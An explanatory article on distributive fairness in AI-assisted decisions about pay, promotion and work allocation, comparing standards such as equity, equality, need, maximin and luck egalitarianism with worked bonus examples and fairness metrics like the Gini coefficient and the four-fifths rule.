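# Distributive fairness in AI-assisted decisions on pay, promotion and work

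## What distributive fairness is and where AI affects it

Distributive fairness is fairness in what people receive. At work, that is mainly pay, but also promotions, hours, shifts and tasks. The idea comes from research on organizational justice, the study of when workers judge their treatment unfair and how they respond. It now matters for software because employers and work platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to price jobs, recommend raises, rate staff and assign work. A program that recommends raises for several thousand people divides money among them, even if its designers never considered how it should be shared. Testing the program's distributive fairness means looking at the resulting shares and asking whether the employer can justify them.

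### One pay complaint, three kinds of fairness

Researchers distinguish distributive fairness from procedural fairness, which concerns how an employer reaches a decision, and from interactional fairness, which concerns how the employer treats and informs people while doing so. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three with the case of a woman who believes that her employer underpays her.

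Suppose an employee earns $60,000, while colleagues with the same job and experience earn $66,000. The $6,000 gap is a matter of distributive fairness. She can argue that her pay is too low for her own contribution, just as someone who works eight hours and is paid for seven has a complaint even without colleagues to compare with. She can also argue that her pay is too low compared with that of others doing the same work. Both arguments go back to equity theory, which holds that rewards should match contributions.

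Suppose she now appeals. Procedural fairness covers whether the company has an appeal process and whether that process is any good. The literature that Robert and colleagues draw on lists six marks of a fair procedure: it is consistent, unbiased, accurate, ethical and open to correction, and it gives the affected parties a hearing. An appeal that goes back to the manager who set the salary does poorly on freedom from bias, even if the manager answers promptly.

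During the appeal, her manager may become rude or decline to explain where the $60,000 came from. Both are failures of interactional fairness, which has an interpersonal side (respect) and an informational side (explanation).

She could get her $6,000 after months of humiliation, or get a courteous hearing under an impeccable procedure and still be paid $60,000. So an employer who shows that every case went through the same steps has not yet shown that anyone's pay is fair. Employers who use software can easily mistake consistent steps for fair pay, because software is good at applying the same steps to every case.

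If the company finds that it did underpay her, it can raise her salary and pay her the lost wages. This is restorative justice, which aims to repair the harm to the injured person. The company can also punish whoever caused the disparity, which is retributive justice. Treating workers fairly is also in the company's own interest, because workers who think their treatment is unfair often put in less effort or leave.

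### How AI enters pay, promotion and work

To set pay, an employer decides what level a job sits at, finds out what other employers pay for such a job, sets a salary range, and then places a person in that range through a job offer or an annual raise. AI can be used at each of these steps. *На сколько вам повысят зарплату?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on American pay software, describes several cases. Reddit collects information on salaries at other companies. Booking.com uses what candidates said in interviews to prepare their offers. Nextdoor compares a newcomer's proposed pay with that of current staff, so it can see before hiring whether the offer would create a pay gap it cannot explain.

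An early error in setting pay affects every step that depends on it. If software places a job one level too low, its pay will be benchmarked against lower-level jobs, and every later percentage raise will be calculated from too low a base. If most of the people in the under-leveled jobs are women, the error creates a pay gap between men and women even though no step used gender.

Small differences in annual raises can add up over time. US employers plan merit raises averaging 3.2% of base pay for 2027, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Employers Plan to Continue With Moderate Pay Increases in 2027, per Marsh* (2026). A program could keep to that average by recommending 2.2% for one person and 4.2% for another. If both started on $60,000 and the pattern held for five years, they would earn about $66,900 and $73,700. That is a gap of about $6,800, even though the employer stayed within budget every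 year.

In promotion, AI is typically used before the decision itself, to turn performance data into ratings or to rank staff and produce a shortlist from which managers choose. Robert and colleagues point out that performance scores also reflect how well employees get on with the manager who rates them and how much support co-workers offer. A model that predicts future success from past scores carries those influences into its predictions. Employers in the survey that PLANSPONSOR covered expect to promote only about 8.4% of their staff in 2027, or 84 people in a company of 1,000, so an employee whom the software leaves off the shortlist may never be discussed. About 41% of employers promote people as the need arises rather than at fixed times of year, according to WorldatWork (2026), an association for pay professionals. Those companies have no single date on which to compare the employees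 who were promoted with those who were not.

The distribution of work is less visible than the distribution of pay, but it can have the same effect on what people earn. Robert and colleagues describe a fictional shop where Brandon, a salesperson on commission, wants the busy shifts, but the manager tends to give the better ones to Dennis, whose constraints the manager knows better. Suppose a busy shift earns $100 in commission and a quiet one $40. If Dennis works three more busy shifts a week than Brandon, and Brandon works three more quiet ones, Dennis earns $180 more for the same hours at the same commission rate. Scheduling software could end the favoritism by using only the availability that each employee declares. It could also do harm, because a manager may know about an unreliable car or a child-care problem that nobody entered into the system.

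On ride-hailing and delivery platforms, software offers workers each trip and often sets its price. Robert and colleagues suggest that interactional and procedural fairness may matter most there, since the app is the worker's main contact with the company, and that distributive fairness may matter more in conventional firms, where staff can compare wages. This seems only partly right, because drivers who cannot see one another's earnings will complain less about unequal shares, but the shares may be just as unequal. An outside test is then the only way to find out.

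### Two systems: IBM and Albemarle

IBM has experimented with machine learning in pay decisions since 2010 and is now adding generative AI to its system, Compensation Advisor. According to Antipov, the system uses an employee's skills, how scarce those skills are on the labor market, and how long the employee has been in the current role. It recommends a raise and lets the manager compare alternatives. The manager sets the final figure and can reject the recommendation.

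Albemarle, a chemicals company with about 7,000 employees, built a system called Comp-Pilot that recommends an offer for each new hire. CHRO Association's *How Albemarle Built Trust in AI-Assisted Decisions (Webinar Recap)* (2026) describes the system, based on a talk by the company's head of personnel. Albemarle trained Comp-Pilot on its pay philosophy, internal equity data (what comparable colleagues earn) and external market benchmarks. Specialists in pay and human resources review each recommendation and have the final say. The company has since extended the system to promotions.

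Both companies leave the decision to a person, but whoever chooses the system's inputs has already made much of the distributive choice. A system that gives weight to scarce skills will recommend more for one of two equally diligent employees because the market happens to be short of that employee's skills. People disagree about whether this is fair, but someone at IBM chose to weight scarcity before any manager saw a recommendation. Using internal equity data to compare an offer with current salaries helps keep a newcomer's pay in line with colleagues' pay, but it also passes on any unfairness in those salaries.

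Albemarle reports that the time to calculate an offer fell from days to minutes, that pay staff saved 10% to 20% of their routine work, and that hiring managers were more satisfied and could see more of the reasoning behind a recommendation. It also says it applies the same pay logic more consistently across roles and countries. The company itself gave these results to an association of personnel chiefs, and even if they are accurate, they concern speed and procedure rather than who received what. Antipov notes that employers hope such tools will remove unjustified differences in pay, but that the tools may also take away a worker's chance to negotiate better terms.

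### How common these systems are

The best-known figures come from a July 2026 survey of 1,001 US employers by the consulting firm Marsh, under its older Mercer brand. About 70% used at least some automation in setting pay, and 1% said they had reached an advanced level.

The 70% covers automation in general, not just AI, so an employer could qualify with software that only looks up a raise in a fixed table. Mercer's *Despite geopolitical uncertainty, Canadian employers hold compensation budgets steady* (2026) reports on the sister survey of more than 470 Canadian organizations, in which 57% had at least some automation: 43% had "some", 12% had largely automated processes and 2% were at an advanced level. Three in four of the automating employers were therefore at the lowest level, and a Mercer executive said most of them limit it to repeatable tasks. The US figure may well break down similarly.

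Marsh also asked what employers use AI for, and here the published accounts of the US survey disagree.

| Use of AI in pay | US, per PLANSPONSOR | US, per WorldatWork | Canada, per Mercer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending or planning raises | 50% | not given | 43% |
| Matching jobs to levels | 49% | 53% | 36% |
| Market pricing | 43% | 38% | 38% |
| Pay equity analysis | not given | 13% | 21% |
| Decision support for managers | not given | 12% | not given |

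A different base of respondents would not by itself explain why the two US columns differ, since WorldatWork's version has a higher figure for job matching but a lower one for market pricing. The two outlets may have drawn on different questions. Roughly half of employers use AI to match jobs, and about two in five use it to price them. The 50% figure for raise recommendations, which matters most for distributive fairness, is less certain because it appears in only one of the two accounts. In both countries, far fewer employers use AI to check whether pay is fair than to help set it.

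Other surveys suggest that the use of AI in pay decisions is still at an early stage. Marsh's pay specialist, Tauseef Rahman, said that AI was "not yet having a substantial impact on the compensation function". HR Dive reported that more than half of the personnel and pay professionals whom the consulting firm Korn Ferry surveyed in February 2026 had not begun to experiment with AI in their field. On December 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported on another Marsh survey, of 450 organizations. Antipov, who worked from partial accounts of Bloomberg's story, says more than half of companies were considering AI for pay planning, which does not show how many were using it. All of these figures count employers, so they do not show how many workers have had their pay changed by an AI recommendation.

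### The first design framework, and what it left open

When Robert and colleagues wrote in 2020, they could find no systematic agenda for designing fair AI to manage staff, and they set out to supply one. They began with a review of the literature. A keyword search turned up 61 articles, of which 25, published between 2008 and 2019, dealt with AI fairness in organizations and had something to offer a designer. Distributive fairness figured in 18 of the 25, procedural fairness in 12 and interactional fairness in 6. Not one dealt with redress. (The selection rule may have contributed to that zero, because it asked for papers on one of the three kinds of fairness, and an article purely about redress might not have passed.)

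The vast majority of papers on outcomes compared people with one another, and hardly any compared what a worker put in with what that worker got out. Robert and colleagues suspect this was partly for convenience, because an analyst can compare outcomes across people with a formula or a legal standard, without asking the workers anything. Such comparisons can miss a loss that everyone shares. If a warehouse's software failed to credit the last hour of every eight-hour shift, men and women would lose the same amount and comparisons between groups would show no difference, but each worker would be short an eighth of a day's pay.

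Their framework has four parts. An organization first *operationalizes* fairness by choosing a decision, such as raises, and stating what would count as fair in it. It then examines the data and the model for bias, which can come from how a quantity was measured, which variables the data include, a sample that does not resemble the workforce, or the weights the model gives to each variable. Removing gender from the data is not enough to prevent bias, because other variables can stand in for it. The third part is evaluation, a repeated check of the actual outcomes, and the fourth is redress. The framework also recommends systems that let employees see the data about them, get a plain-language explanation, view their results in charts, and object.

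Robert and colleagues apply the framework to two fictional managers, Bob and Sue, who are equally good at their jobs. Sue took six months of maternity leave. If each brings in $100,000 of sales per month worked, Bob's annual total is $1.2 million and Sue's is $600,000, so a model that ranks by annual sales will recommend Bob for the raise. The repair at the data stage is to exclude the months of leave from the calculation. If Sue has already been underpaid, the redress is a corrected salary with back pay. For the evaluation, they suggest comparing Sue with other employees who took similar leave. This is risky because Sue will look normal among them if the model marked them all down in the same way.

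The framework is more a list of questions than a tested method. Its cases are invented, and Robert and colleagues say they do not mean to resolve them. It is still useful for assessing current practice. In its account of Comp-Pilot, the CHRO Association describes the data, the human review and the explanations given to hiring managers, but mentions no check on the resulting pay and no way for an employee to object.

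TD Synnex, a distributor of computer equipment, addressed its pay gaps before turning to AI. According to Antipov, its management suspected about three years ago that a merger had left people in comparable jobs on very different salaries. An audit confirmed this, and the company spent heavily to close the gaps. It plans to try AI recommendations from the software firm Syndio during pay discussions in 2027. The order matters because a system that used the pre-audit salaries as its baseline would have treated the gaps caused by the merger as normal.

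## Deciding what counts as a fair share

Testing for distributive fairness requires a standard for what people should have received. Someone has to choose that standard, and psychologists, philosophers and economists have proposed several. An invented case shows how much these standards can differ. A company lets an AI system divide a $30,000 bonus pool among four salespeople, each on a salary of $60,000 for a full-time year.

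The high seller sold $1 million in 2,000 hours, in a territory where the same effort yields twice the sales it does elsewhere. The steady seller worked the same number of hours in an ordinary territory and sold $500,000. The new starter joined halfway through the year and sold $200,000 in 1,000 hours. The carer, who works half-time and looks after a sick parent, sold $300,000 in 1,000 hours.

### Pay in proportion to contribution

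Most people's first answer is the equity rule, that rewards should match contributions. Its best-known source is a psychologist at General Electric, J. Stacy Adams. Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, described how workers weigh their inputs (effort, training, seniority) and outcomes (pay, status, perks) against those of someone else, usually a co-worker. In 1965 Adams put the idea as a ratio. A worker sees the exchange as fair when

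own outcomes ÷ own inputs = the other person's outcomes ÷ the other person's inputs.

If the company counts sales as the input, the high seller gets $15,000, the steady seller $7,500, the new starter $3,000 and the carer $4,500. Everyone receives $15 per $1,000 of sales, so the ratios match. If the steady seller thinks hours are the relevant input, the same split looks unfair, because the high seller gets $7.50 an hour and the steady seller $3.75. An equal rate of $5 an hour would give the two full-timers $10,000 each and the other two $5,000 each.

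So a lot depends on who decides what counts as an input, and for Adams it is the worker. An attribute becomes an input when the person who has it notices it and expects a return for it, whatever the employer thinks. Adams gives the example of Paris-born bank clerks who worked beside clerks from the provinces, doing the same work for the same wages, and felt underpaid because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra. The bank knew where its clerks came from but saw no reason to pay more for a Parisian upbringing. In the Japanese factories of the 1950s, by contrast, pay depended on age, education, length of service and family size, and had little to do with output.

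Adams's theory is therefore useful for predicting who will feel cheated, but a poor way to judge whether they are right. Its list of possible inputs includes sex and ethnic background because some workers expected to be rewarded for them. A tester needs a list of inputs that the employer can defend and has to know how much each one counts. Adams left open whether a worker who finished high school and has two years on the job has put in as much as one who left school after ninth grade and has four years.

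Complaints are also an incomplete check, because an employer that waits for them may hear from the steady seller but never from the high seller. Adams expected overpaid workers to feel inequity too, but at a higher threshold. Later results vary by country, according to Newcastle University's *Equity Theory*. In one comparison of car dealers, the Dutch disliked being over-rewarded as well as under-rewarded, while the Americans minded only being under-rewarded.

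The moral case for the equity rule is that it treats people as responsible for what they do. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) reviews this case under the heading of desert, meaning what a person deserves. It lists three common grounds for deserving a share of what a group produces: contribution, effort, and the burdens or sacrifices a person bore. The main objection is that contribution depends partly on luck. Nobody earns a natural talent, and the high seller may have been lucky to get a good territory. It is hard to say what a person deserves when luck and effort cannot be told apart.

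### Equal shares and shares by need

The social psychologist Morton Deutsch argued in 1975 that people use three rules to decide what is fair, and that the choice among them depends on the group's purpose. Groups that mainly want to be productive tend toward equity, those that want to keep good relations among members tend toward equality, and those concerned with members' welfare and development tend toward need. A sales team can have all three goals at once. If the company wants its sellers to pass leads to one another, Deutsch's argument supports paying them $7,500 each, but a company that wants the largest possible sales next quarter has a reason to pay by results.

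Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, suggested in 1980 that people combine the rules. They estimate what a person would deserve under each one, weight the estimates, and add them up. If the company gives half the weight to sales and half to equality, the high seller should get $11,250, the steady seller $7,500, the new starter $5,250 and the carer $6,000. This seems a realistic picture of how managers think, but the choice of weights needs its own justification.

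The best argument for equality is that people have equal moral worth, so anyone who claims a larger share owes the others a reason they could accept. Without such a reason, the shares should be equal. Kuppler and colleagues list three objections to equality: the loss of incentives, the neglect of personal responsibility, and "leveling down", which means reaching equality by making someone worse off and nobody better off. An example from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates the last objection. Two people share three items, which one values at 45, 20 and 35 and the other at 35, 40 and 25. A perfectly equal division gives each person a value of 35 and leaves one item unused. Another division gives them 45 and 65, which is unequal but better for both.

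Need can matter more than equality when falling short is disastrous. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, imagine ten people who each need five units of medicine to survive, with only forty units available. If each got an equal share of four units, everyone would die. Bonuses are rarely a matter of survival, but suppose the carer faces $6,000 of care costs and can't otherwise pay them. A company could cover those first and split the other $24,000 equally, which gives the carer $12,000 and the others $6,000 each. Someone would have to decide which needs count and how much is enough, and the need rule doesn't settle how to divide any money left over once everyone has enough. The employer would also have to ask about its employees' private lives.

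### Market pay

Many employers would say that fair pay is whatever other employers would pay. The economic argument for this view is that pay should match a worker's marginal product, the revenue the worker adds, and the political argument is that people who trade freely should keep what they agree on. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) associates Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick with the view that people deserve equal treatment, regardless of outcomes. A practical argument is that a company that ignores the market will lose staff.

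Suppose a rival would pay the high seller $20,000 more, and the steady seller and the new starter $5,000 more each. The rival has no half-time jobs, so it would offer the carer nothing. Matching these offers would use up the pool and leave the carer without a bonus.

Thurow (1973) raised a fundamental objection to this standard in *Toward a Definition of Economic Justice*. Market demand weights people's wants by their wealth, so someone with no money can have needs but no economic demand. Market incomes can therefore be no fairer than the distribution of wealth behind them. In the bonus case, the high seller's territory may be lucrative simply because rich customers live there. A rival employer may also see the $1 million without knowing how much of it came from the territory, and its offer would then repeat the company's own error.

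### The worst off and the unlucky

The philosopher John Rawls argued that some people may have more than others only if this does as much as possible for those who have least. He meant this rule, called the difference principle, for the institutions of a whole society, so applying it to a bonus pool takes it beyond its intended scope. The more general rule, called maximin, is to choose the allocation in which the worst-off person does best.

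The result depends on what the company counts. If it counts only the pay it gave each person that year, the full-timers earned $60,000 each and the new starter and the carer $30,000 each, so the new starter and the carer should get $15,000 each and the full-timers nothing. If the new starter also earned $30,000 elsewhere before joining, and the company counts that too, the carer should get the whole pool.

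Incentives can change which split maximin recommends. Suppose the full-timers responded to an equal split by selling less, and next year's pool shrank to $8,000. The two lower earners would then get $4,000 each, less than the $5,000 they would get from a full pool shared by hours. Maximin would now recommend the unequal split by hours. This dependence on people's reactions makes maximin much harder to audit than equality. As Hertweck and colleagues note, a tester can check equality from the actual shares, but checking whether the worst off could have done better requires knowing which other allocations were possible and how people would have reacted to them.

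Rawls gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle. For the sales team, that means asking how the high seller got the territory before asking how to divide the bonus. If the steady seller never had a chance at it, treating the lowest paid generously does not address that unfairness.

Luck egalitarians start from the same complaint. Parfit (1997) states the basic principle as "It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others", and notes that one might add "through no fault or choice of theirs". With that addition, the territory should not affect the bonus. Halving the high seller's sales to remove the territory's advantage leaves $500,000, the same as the steady seller's. The company would then pay $20 per $1,000 of adjusted sales, which gives $10,000 to each of the full-timers, $4,000 to the new starter and $6,000 to the carer.

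The carer's hours are harder to classify as luck or choice. Luck egalitarians separate brute luck, which a person could not avoid, from option luck, the result of a gamble the person could have declined. Working half-time to look after a parent can be described as a choice, but Kuppler and colleagues report an argument that someone who stays at home with a child should still be compensated for lost earnings, because that choice benefits society. If the company accepts the same argument for the carer and rewards adjusted sales per hour, the carer gets the most, $9,000, while the full-timers get $7,500 each and the new starter gets $6,000. Critics of luck egalitarianism say that it is too harsh on people whose own choices turned out badly, and that in practice luck and choice are too entangled to separate.

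### Where the standards agree

| Standard | High seller | Steady seller | New starter | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Equity, by sales | $15,000 | $7,500 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Equity, by hours | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Need first, the rest equally | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Market offers | $20,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
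| Maximin, on the year's pay here | $0 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Luck removed: territory | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Luck removed: territory and hours | $7,500 | $7,500 | $6,000 | $9,000 |

The high seller's fair share ranges from nothing to $20,000 depending on the standard, so it is hard to test the AI's amounts without first arguing about which standard is fair. But the rankings vary less than the amounts. No standard gives the steady seller more than the high seller, so if the AI did, the company should look for a mistake before it debates standards. The carer gets at least as much as the new starter in every row except market offers.

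In the table, the high seller comes out ahead of the steady seller only under equity by sales and market offers, the two standards that give credit for the territory. Deciding whether a good territory deserves a reward would therefore settle most of the argument between those two employees. For the carer, the open questions are whether reduced hours should reduce the bonus and whether need counts at all.

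### Why fairness metrics do not settle the choice

Computer scientists have devised many fairness metrics, formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups such as men and women, but none readily supplies a standard for fair shares. Kuppler and colleagues looked for the theory of justice behind each common metric and found the connection weak. Metrics that compare error rates apply the idea of equal opportunity to errors. Those that compare rates of favorable decisions fit luck egalitarianism, because they disregard differences linked to unchosen traits such as sex. The researchers found no decision metrics for desert, need or priority for the worst off.

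Scholars disagree about which view of fairness demographic parity reflects. A system meets this test when it gives two groups favorable decisions at the same rate. Kuppler and colleagues call it luck-egalitarian and note that others call it egalitarian, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reports that technical work has often used it to express the liberal idea of equal treatment. A company can announce that it passed this test without saying which of these views it holds.

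Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, worked out what a tester assumes by choosing each fairness metric. Suppose the AI decides only who gets a bonus. A tester who wants equal bonus rates for men and women assumes that everyone has the same claim to one. A tester who compares those rates only among people who merit a bonus assumes that nobody else has a claim. That tester also needs a list of who merits one. Both testers assume that a bonus is worth the same to everyone who gets it.

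That list requires a theory of desert. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) treats the decision a person deserves as a hidden variable, distinct from the recorded decision. If a company based last year's bonuses on sales, for example, using those bonuses to measure what people deserved would treat a salesperson's territory as merit.

Kuppler and colleagues recommend separating prediction from decision. Forecasting next year's sales is a prediction task, and the forecast should be accurate, even about differences that unfair treatment caused. Deciding what those sales entitle a person to is a separate task, and most of the moral questions should be settled there. I would caution that a sales forecast used to set pay can be accurate because the company keeps giving the same people the good territories.

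According to Hertweck and colleagues, once a standard is in place, a tester should check how far individuals' shares depart from it, because no real system gives everyone exactly the right share. The tester should then use group metrics to check whether the departures fall mostly on one group. Their example has six hourly wages from €10 to €60, shared between groups A and B. In one version, the groups alternate up the scale, starting with A. In the other, B's members earn €10, €20 and €30 and A's earn €40, €50 and €60. The worst-off person earns €10 in both, so the two versions are equal under maximin, but the second concentrates low pay in group B.

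A tester can also make a mistake by applying a standard for individuals to group averages. Suppose the standard is that everyone should earn at least $15 an hour. If nineteen women earn $14 and one earns $40, the women's average is $15.30, and the group passes although 95% of its members fall short. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of each group that meets the threshold.

### What to write down before testing

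The company should choose its standard before anyone sees the results, because results sway people's judgment of what is fair. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) described an algorithm that would award a valuable qualification to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They told each worker at random that they had passed or failed, and varied whether the algorithm's error rates differed across demographic groups. Workers rated the algorithm fairer when they passed and when the error rates were similar, but passing had the larger effect.

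A company that doesn't write down what it considers a fair share may get the software's default. Hosseini and Khanna gave four language models from 2024 a series of division problems, asking each model 100 times per problem. The models rarely produced the least unequal division, which people often prefer, and when they weren't told to be fair, they chose the division with the largest total benefit. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose from a menu, they consistently picked equal divisions. Newer models may behave differently, but an employer can't defend a standard that changes with the format of the question.

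Baumann and colleagues identify four choices behind any group test: the benefit, the groups, the claims and the pattern. With the tolerance that Hertweck and colleagues' approach requires, an organization has five things to write down:

- **The benefit.** This could be the bonus alone or the year's total pay, and the maximin result above shows how much that matters.
- **The people and groups to compare.** *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) specifies groups whose membership gives nobody a moral reason to receive more, such as men and women.
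- **What justifies a larger share.** The company should name the evidence it will accept, such as sales or hours, and the circumstances it will adjust for, such as territory.
- **The pattern.** People with equal claims might get equal shares, or a guaranteed minimum. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) describes a combination in which the company does the best it can for the worst-off group among people who contributed equally.
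- **The tolerance.** The company should say how far one person's share, or a group's average, may depart from the standard, and which takes priority if correcting one worsens the other.

It should also record its reasons. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) criticizes earlier work that derived its metrics from Rawls and defended the choice only by pointing to Rawls's influence.

Suppose the company decides to share the bonus in proportion to sales, counting sales from the best territory at half their value, and to accept errors of up to $1,000 per person. The AI recommends $14,000 for the high seller, $8,000 for the steady seller, $3,500 for the new starter and $4,500 for the carer. This recommendation fails because the high seller gets $4,000 too much, the steady seller $2,000 too little and the carer $1,500 too little. If the company had chosen unadjusted sales, the same recommendation would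 have passed, because nobody's share would have been wrong by more than $1,000.

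## Turning a standard of fairness into a measure

A company with four salespeople can compare each bonus with the standard and calculate the errors in dollars, but a company with four thousand employees needs a measure, a formula that reduces all the shares to one or a few numbers. Each formula rests on its own assumptions about who has a claim to what, so the measure has to match the company's written standard.

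### How unequal the shares are

The best-known measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient. For *n* workers with average pay μ, the formula is

G = (sum of |pay of *i* − pay of *j*| over all *i* and *j*) ÷ (2*n*²μ).

It is 0 when everyone receives the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group receives everything.

Suppose four workers contribute 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of output and share a pool of $100. If pay is proportional to output, the pay differences within the six pairs of workers are $10, $20, $30, $10, $20 and $10, or $100 in total. The formula counts each pair in both directions, which makes $200, and divides by 2 × 16 × $25 = $800, giving a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

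| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units contributed | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | |
| Proportional split, pay | $10 | $20 | $30 | $40 | 0.25 |
| Proportional split, pay per unit | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0 |
| Equal split, pay | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 | 0 |
| Equal split, pay per unit | $2.50 | $1.25 | $0.83 | $0.63 | 0.29 |

The Gini coefficient tests the equality rule when it is calculated on pay, and the equity rule when it is calculated on pay per unit. An equal split therefore looks perfect on the first measure and unequal on the second, while a proportional split does the opposite. A company that wants to remove the luck of a good sales territory would instead divide pay by contribution adjusted for territory.

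The Theil index, an alternative to the Gini, is the average of *r* × ln(*r*) over all workers, where *r* is a worker's pay divided by the average pay and ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0.106 for pay under the proportional split and 0.144 for pay per unit under the equal split, so here it agrees with the Gini.

The Theil index has the advantage of separating exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. The between-group part is the sum, over groups, of the group's share of all pay × ln(group average ÷ overall average). In the earlier example, groups A and B shared six hourly wages from €10 to €60. The total Theil index is 0.129 however the company assigns these wages. If the two groups alternate up the scale, the between-group part is 0.010, or 8% of the total. If B has the three lowest wages, it is 0.095, or 73%. The Gini is 0.28 in both cases, so it can't be used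 to tell them apart.

Neither index reflects how much there is to share, so a company that paid all four workers $10 would score a perfect 0. Maximin puts the worst-off person first, so its natural measure is the lowest payment or, in a large workforce, the average pay of the lowest-paid tenth. The lowest-paid tenth's share of total pay is also common, but like the Gini it doesn't reflect the size of the total.

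Suppose the equal split discourages the two biggest contributors and the pool shrinks to $72, or $18 each. The worst-off worker still gets more than the $10 paid under the proportional split, but the average falls from $25 to $18. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) describes a measure that can weigh these two effects against each other, the generalized Gini function. It lists payments from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a weight that never increases along the list, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the proportional split scores 20 and the shrunken equal split 18. If all the weight goes on the lowest payment, the function becomes maximin and the equal split scores higher. If the weights are all the same, the function is the plain average. The choice of weights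 therefore reflects how much total pay the company would give up for equality.

Kumar and Yeoh also describe the Pigou–Dalton principle, which such functions are usually designed to satisfy. Under this principle, a transfer from someone better off to someone worse off should improve the score. This can conflict with the equity rule, because moving $5 from the fourth worker to the first counts as an improvement even though the fourth produced four times as much. A tester who believes in the equity rule should apply these functions only to pay per unit.

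### Envy-freeness, for shifts and deliveries

Two colleagues may value the same Saturday shift differently, even though a dollar is worth much the same to both. For tasks and hours, a tester can use envy-freeness, which holds when nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of tasks and hours. If one worker wants early shifts and another wants late ones, a rota can be envy-free even though they work different hours. When only money is divided, everyone prefers more, so only an equal split is envy-free.

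An envy-free division may not exist. In *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders*, Hosseini and Schierreich (2025) give the simplest example, with one order and two couriers, and study two weaker standards. An allocation is envy-free up to one order if each courier's envy would disappear once a single order was removed from that courier's own bundle. The minimax share is the lowest level to which a planner could reduce the heaviest workload, and an allocation meets this standard if no courier's workload exceeds it.

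An invented example shows how the three can diverge. Two couriers have four orders to deliver from a depot. Two stops are on the same road, 3 and 5 kilometers out, and the other two are on separate roads, 4 and 2 kilometers out. If one courier takes both stops on the shared road, that courier drives 10 kilometers there and back, while the other drives 12 and envies the first. In the only envy-free plan, one courier takes the 5- and 2-kilometer stops and the other takes the 3- and 4-kilometer stops, so each drives 14 kilometers. Both are worse off because both now drive the shared road.

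The first plan seems clearly better because it is envy-free up to one order and meets the minimax share of 12 kilometers. But Hosseini and Schierreich found a general conflict between their rule against wasted journeys and envy-freeness, including its relaxations. For some sets of orders, no plan satisfies both. Their model also treats every kilometer as a burden, which suits couriers on a fixed salary, but couriers paid by distance may all prefer the longer route.

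### Pay gaps between groups

The raw pay gap between men and women is

(men's average pay − women's average pay) ÷ men's average pay.

The adjusted pay gap is the part that remains when the tester compares people who are alike in job, grade, experience or whatever other factors the employer accepts as reasons for higher pay. Analysts usually estimate it with a regression such as

ln(pay) = *a* + *b* × woman + *c* × grade + *d* × experience + error,

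where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The adjusted gap is then 1 − *e*^*b*, which is close to −*b* when the gap is small.

Suppose a company has 100 men and 100 women, all analysts or managers. Male analysts earn $60,000 and male managers $100,000, and women in each grade earn 2% less. Half the men are managers, but only a fifth of the women are. Men average $80,000 and women $66,640, so the raw gap is 16.7% and the gap adjusted for grade is 2%.

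The raw gap tests whether the two groups receive equal pay, whatever jobs they do. The adjusted gap tests the equity rule, treating grade as the input that justifies a larger share. Neither figure is more correct. The adjusted gap of 2% would reassure someone who believes the company promotes fairly, but someone who doubts that would regard grade as a tainted variable, one that may result from unfair treatment. Analysts can decompose the raw gap into the parts each factor accounts for, but they cannot tell from this calculation which factors are legitimate.

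### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Promotion is usually a yes-or-no decision, so measures of its fairness are based on numbers of people instead of amounts of money. A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number considered. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Both formulas appear in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), which covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion.

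*Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, gives a worked example in which an employer's software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), for an impact ratio of 0.979. The rates differ more when the auditor combines sex with race and ethnicity. The software selects 52.2% of white men but 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%), for an impact ratio of 0.789.

The best-known cutoff for this ratio is the four-fifths rule. Guidelines from 1978, published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), state that federal agencies will generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The commission is now moving to withdraw those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio for Native American women was 0.789, just below the cutoff, but it would have been 0.90 if the software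 had selected one more of them.

Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The four-fifths rule is therefore an initial check, and a ratio of 0.81 does not by itself rule out adverse impact.

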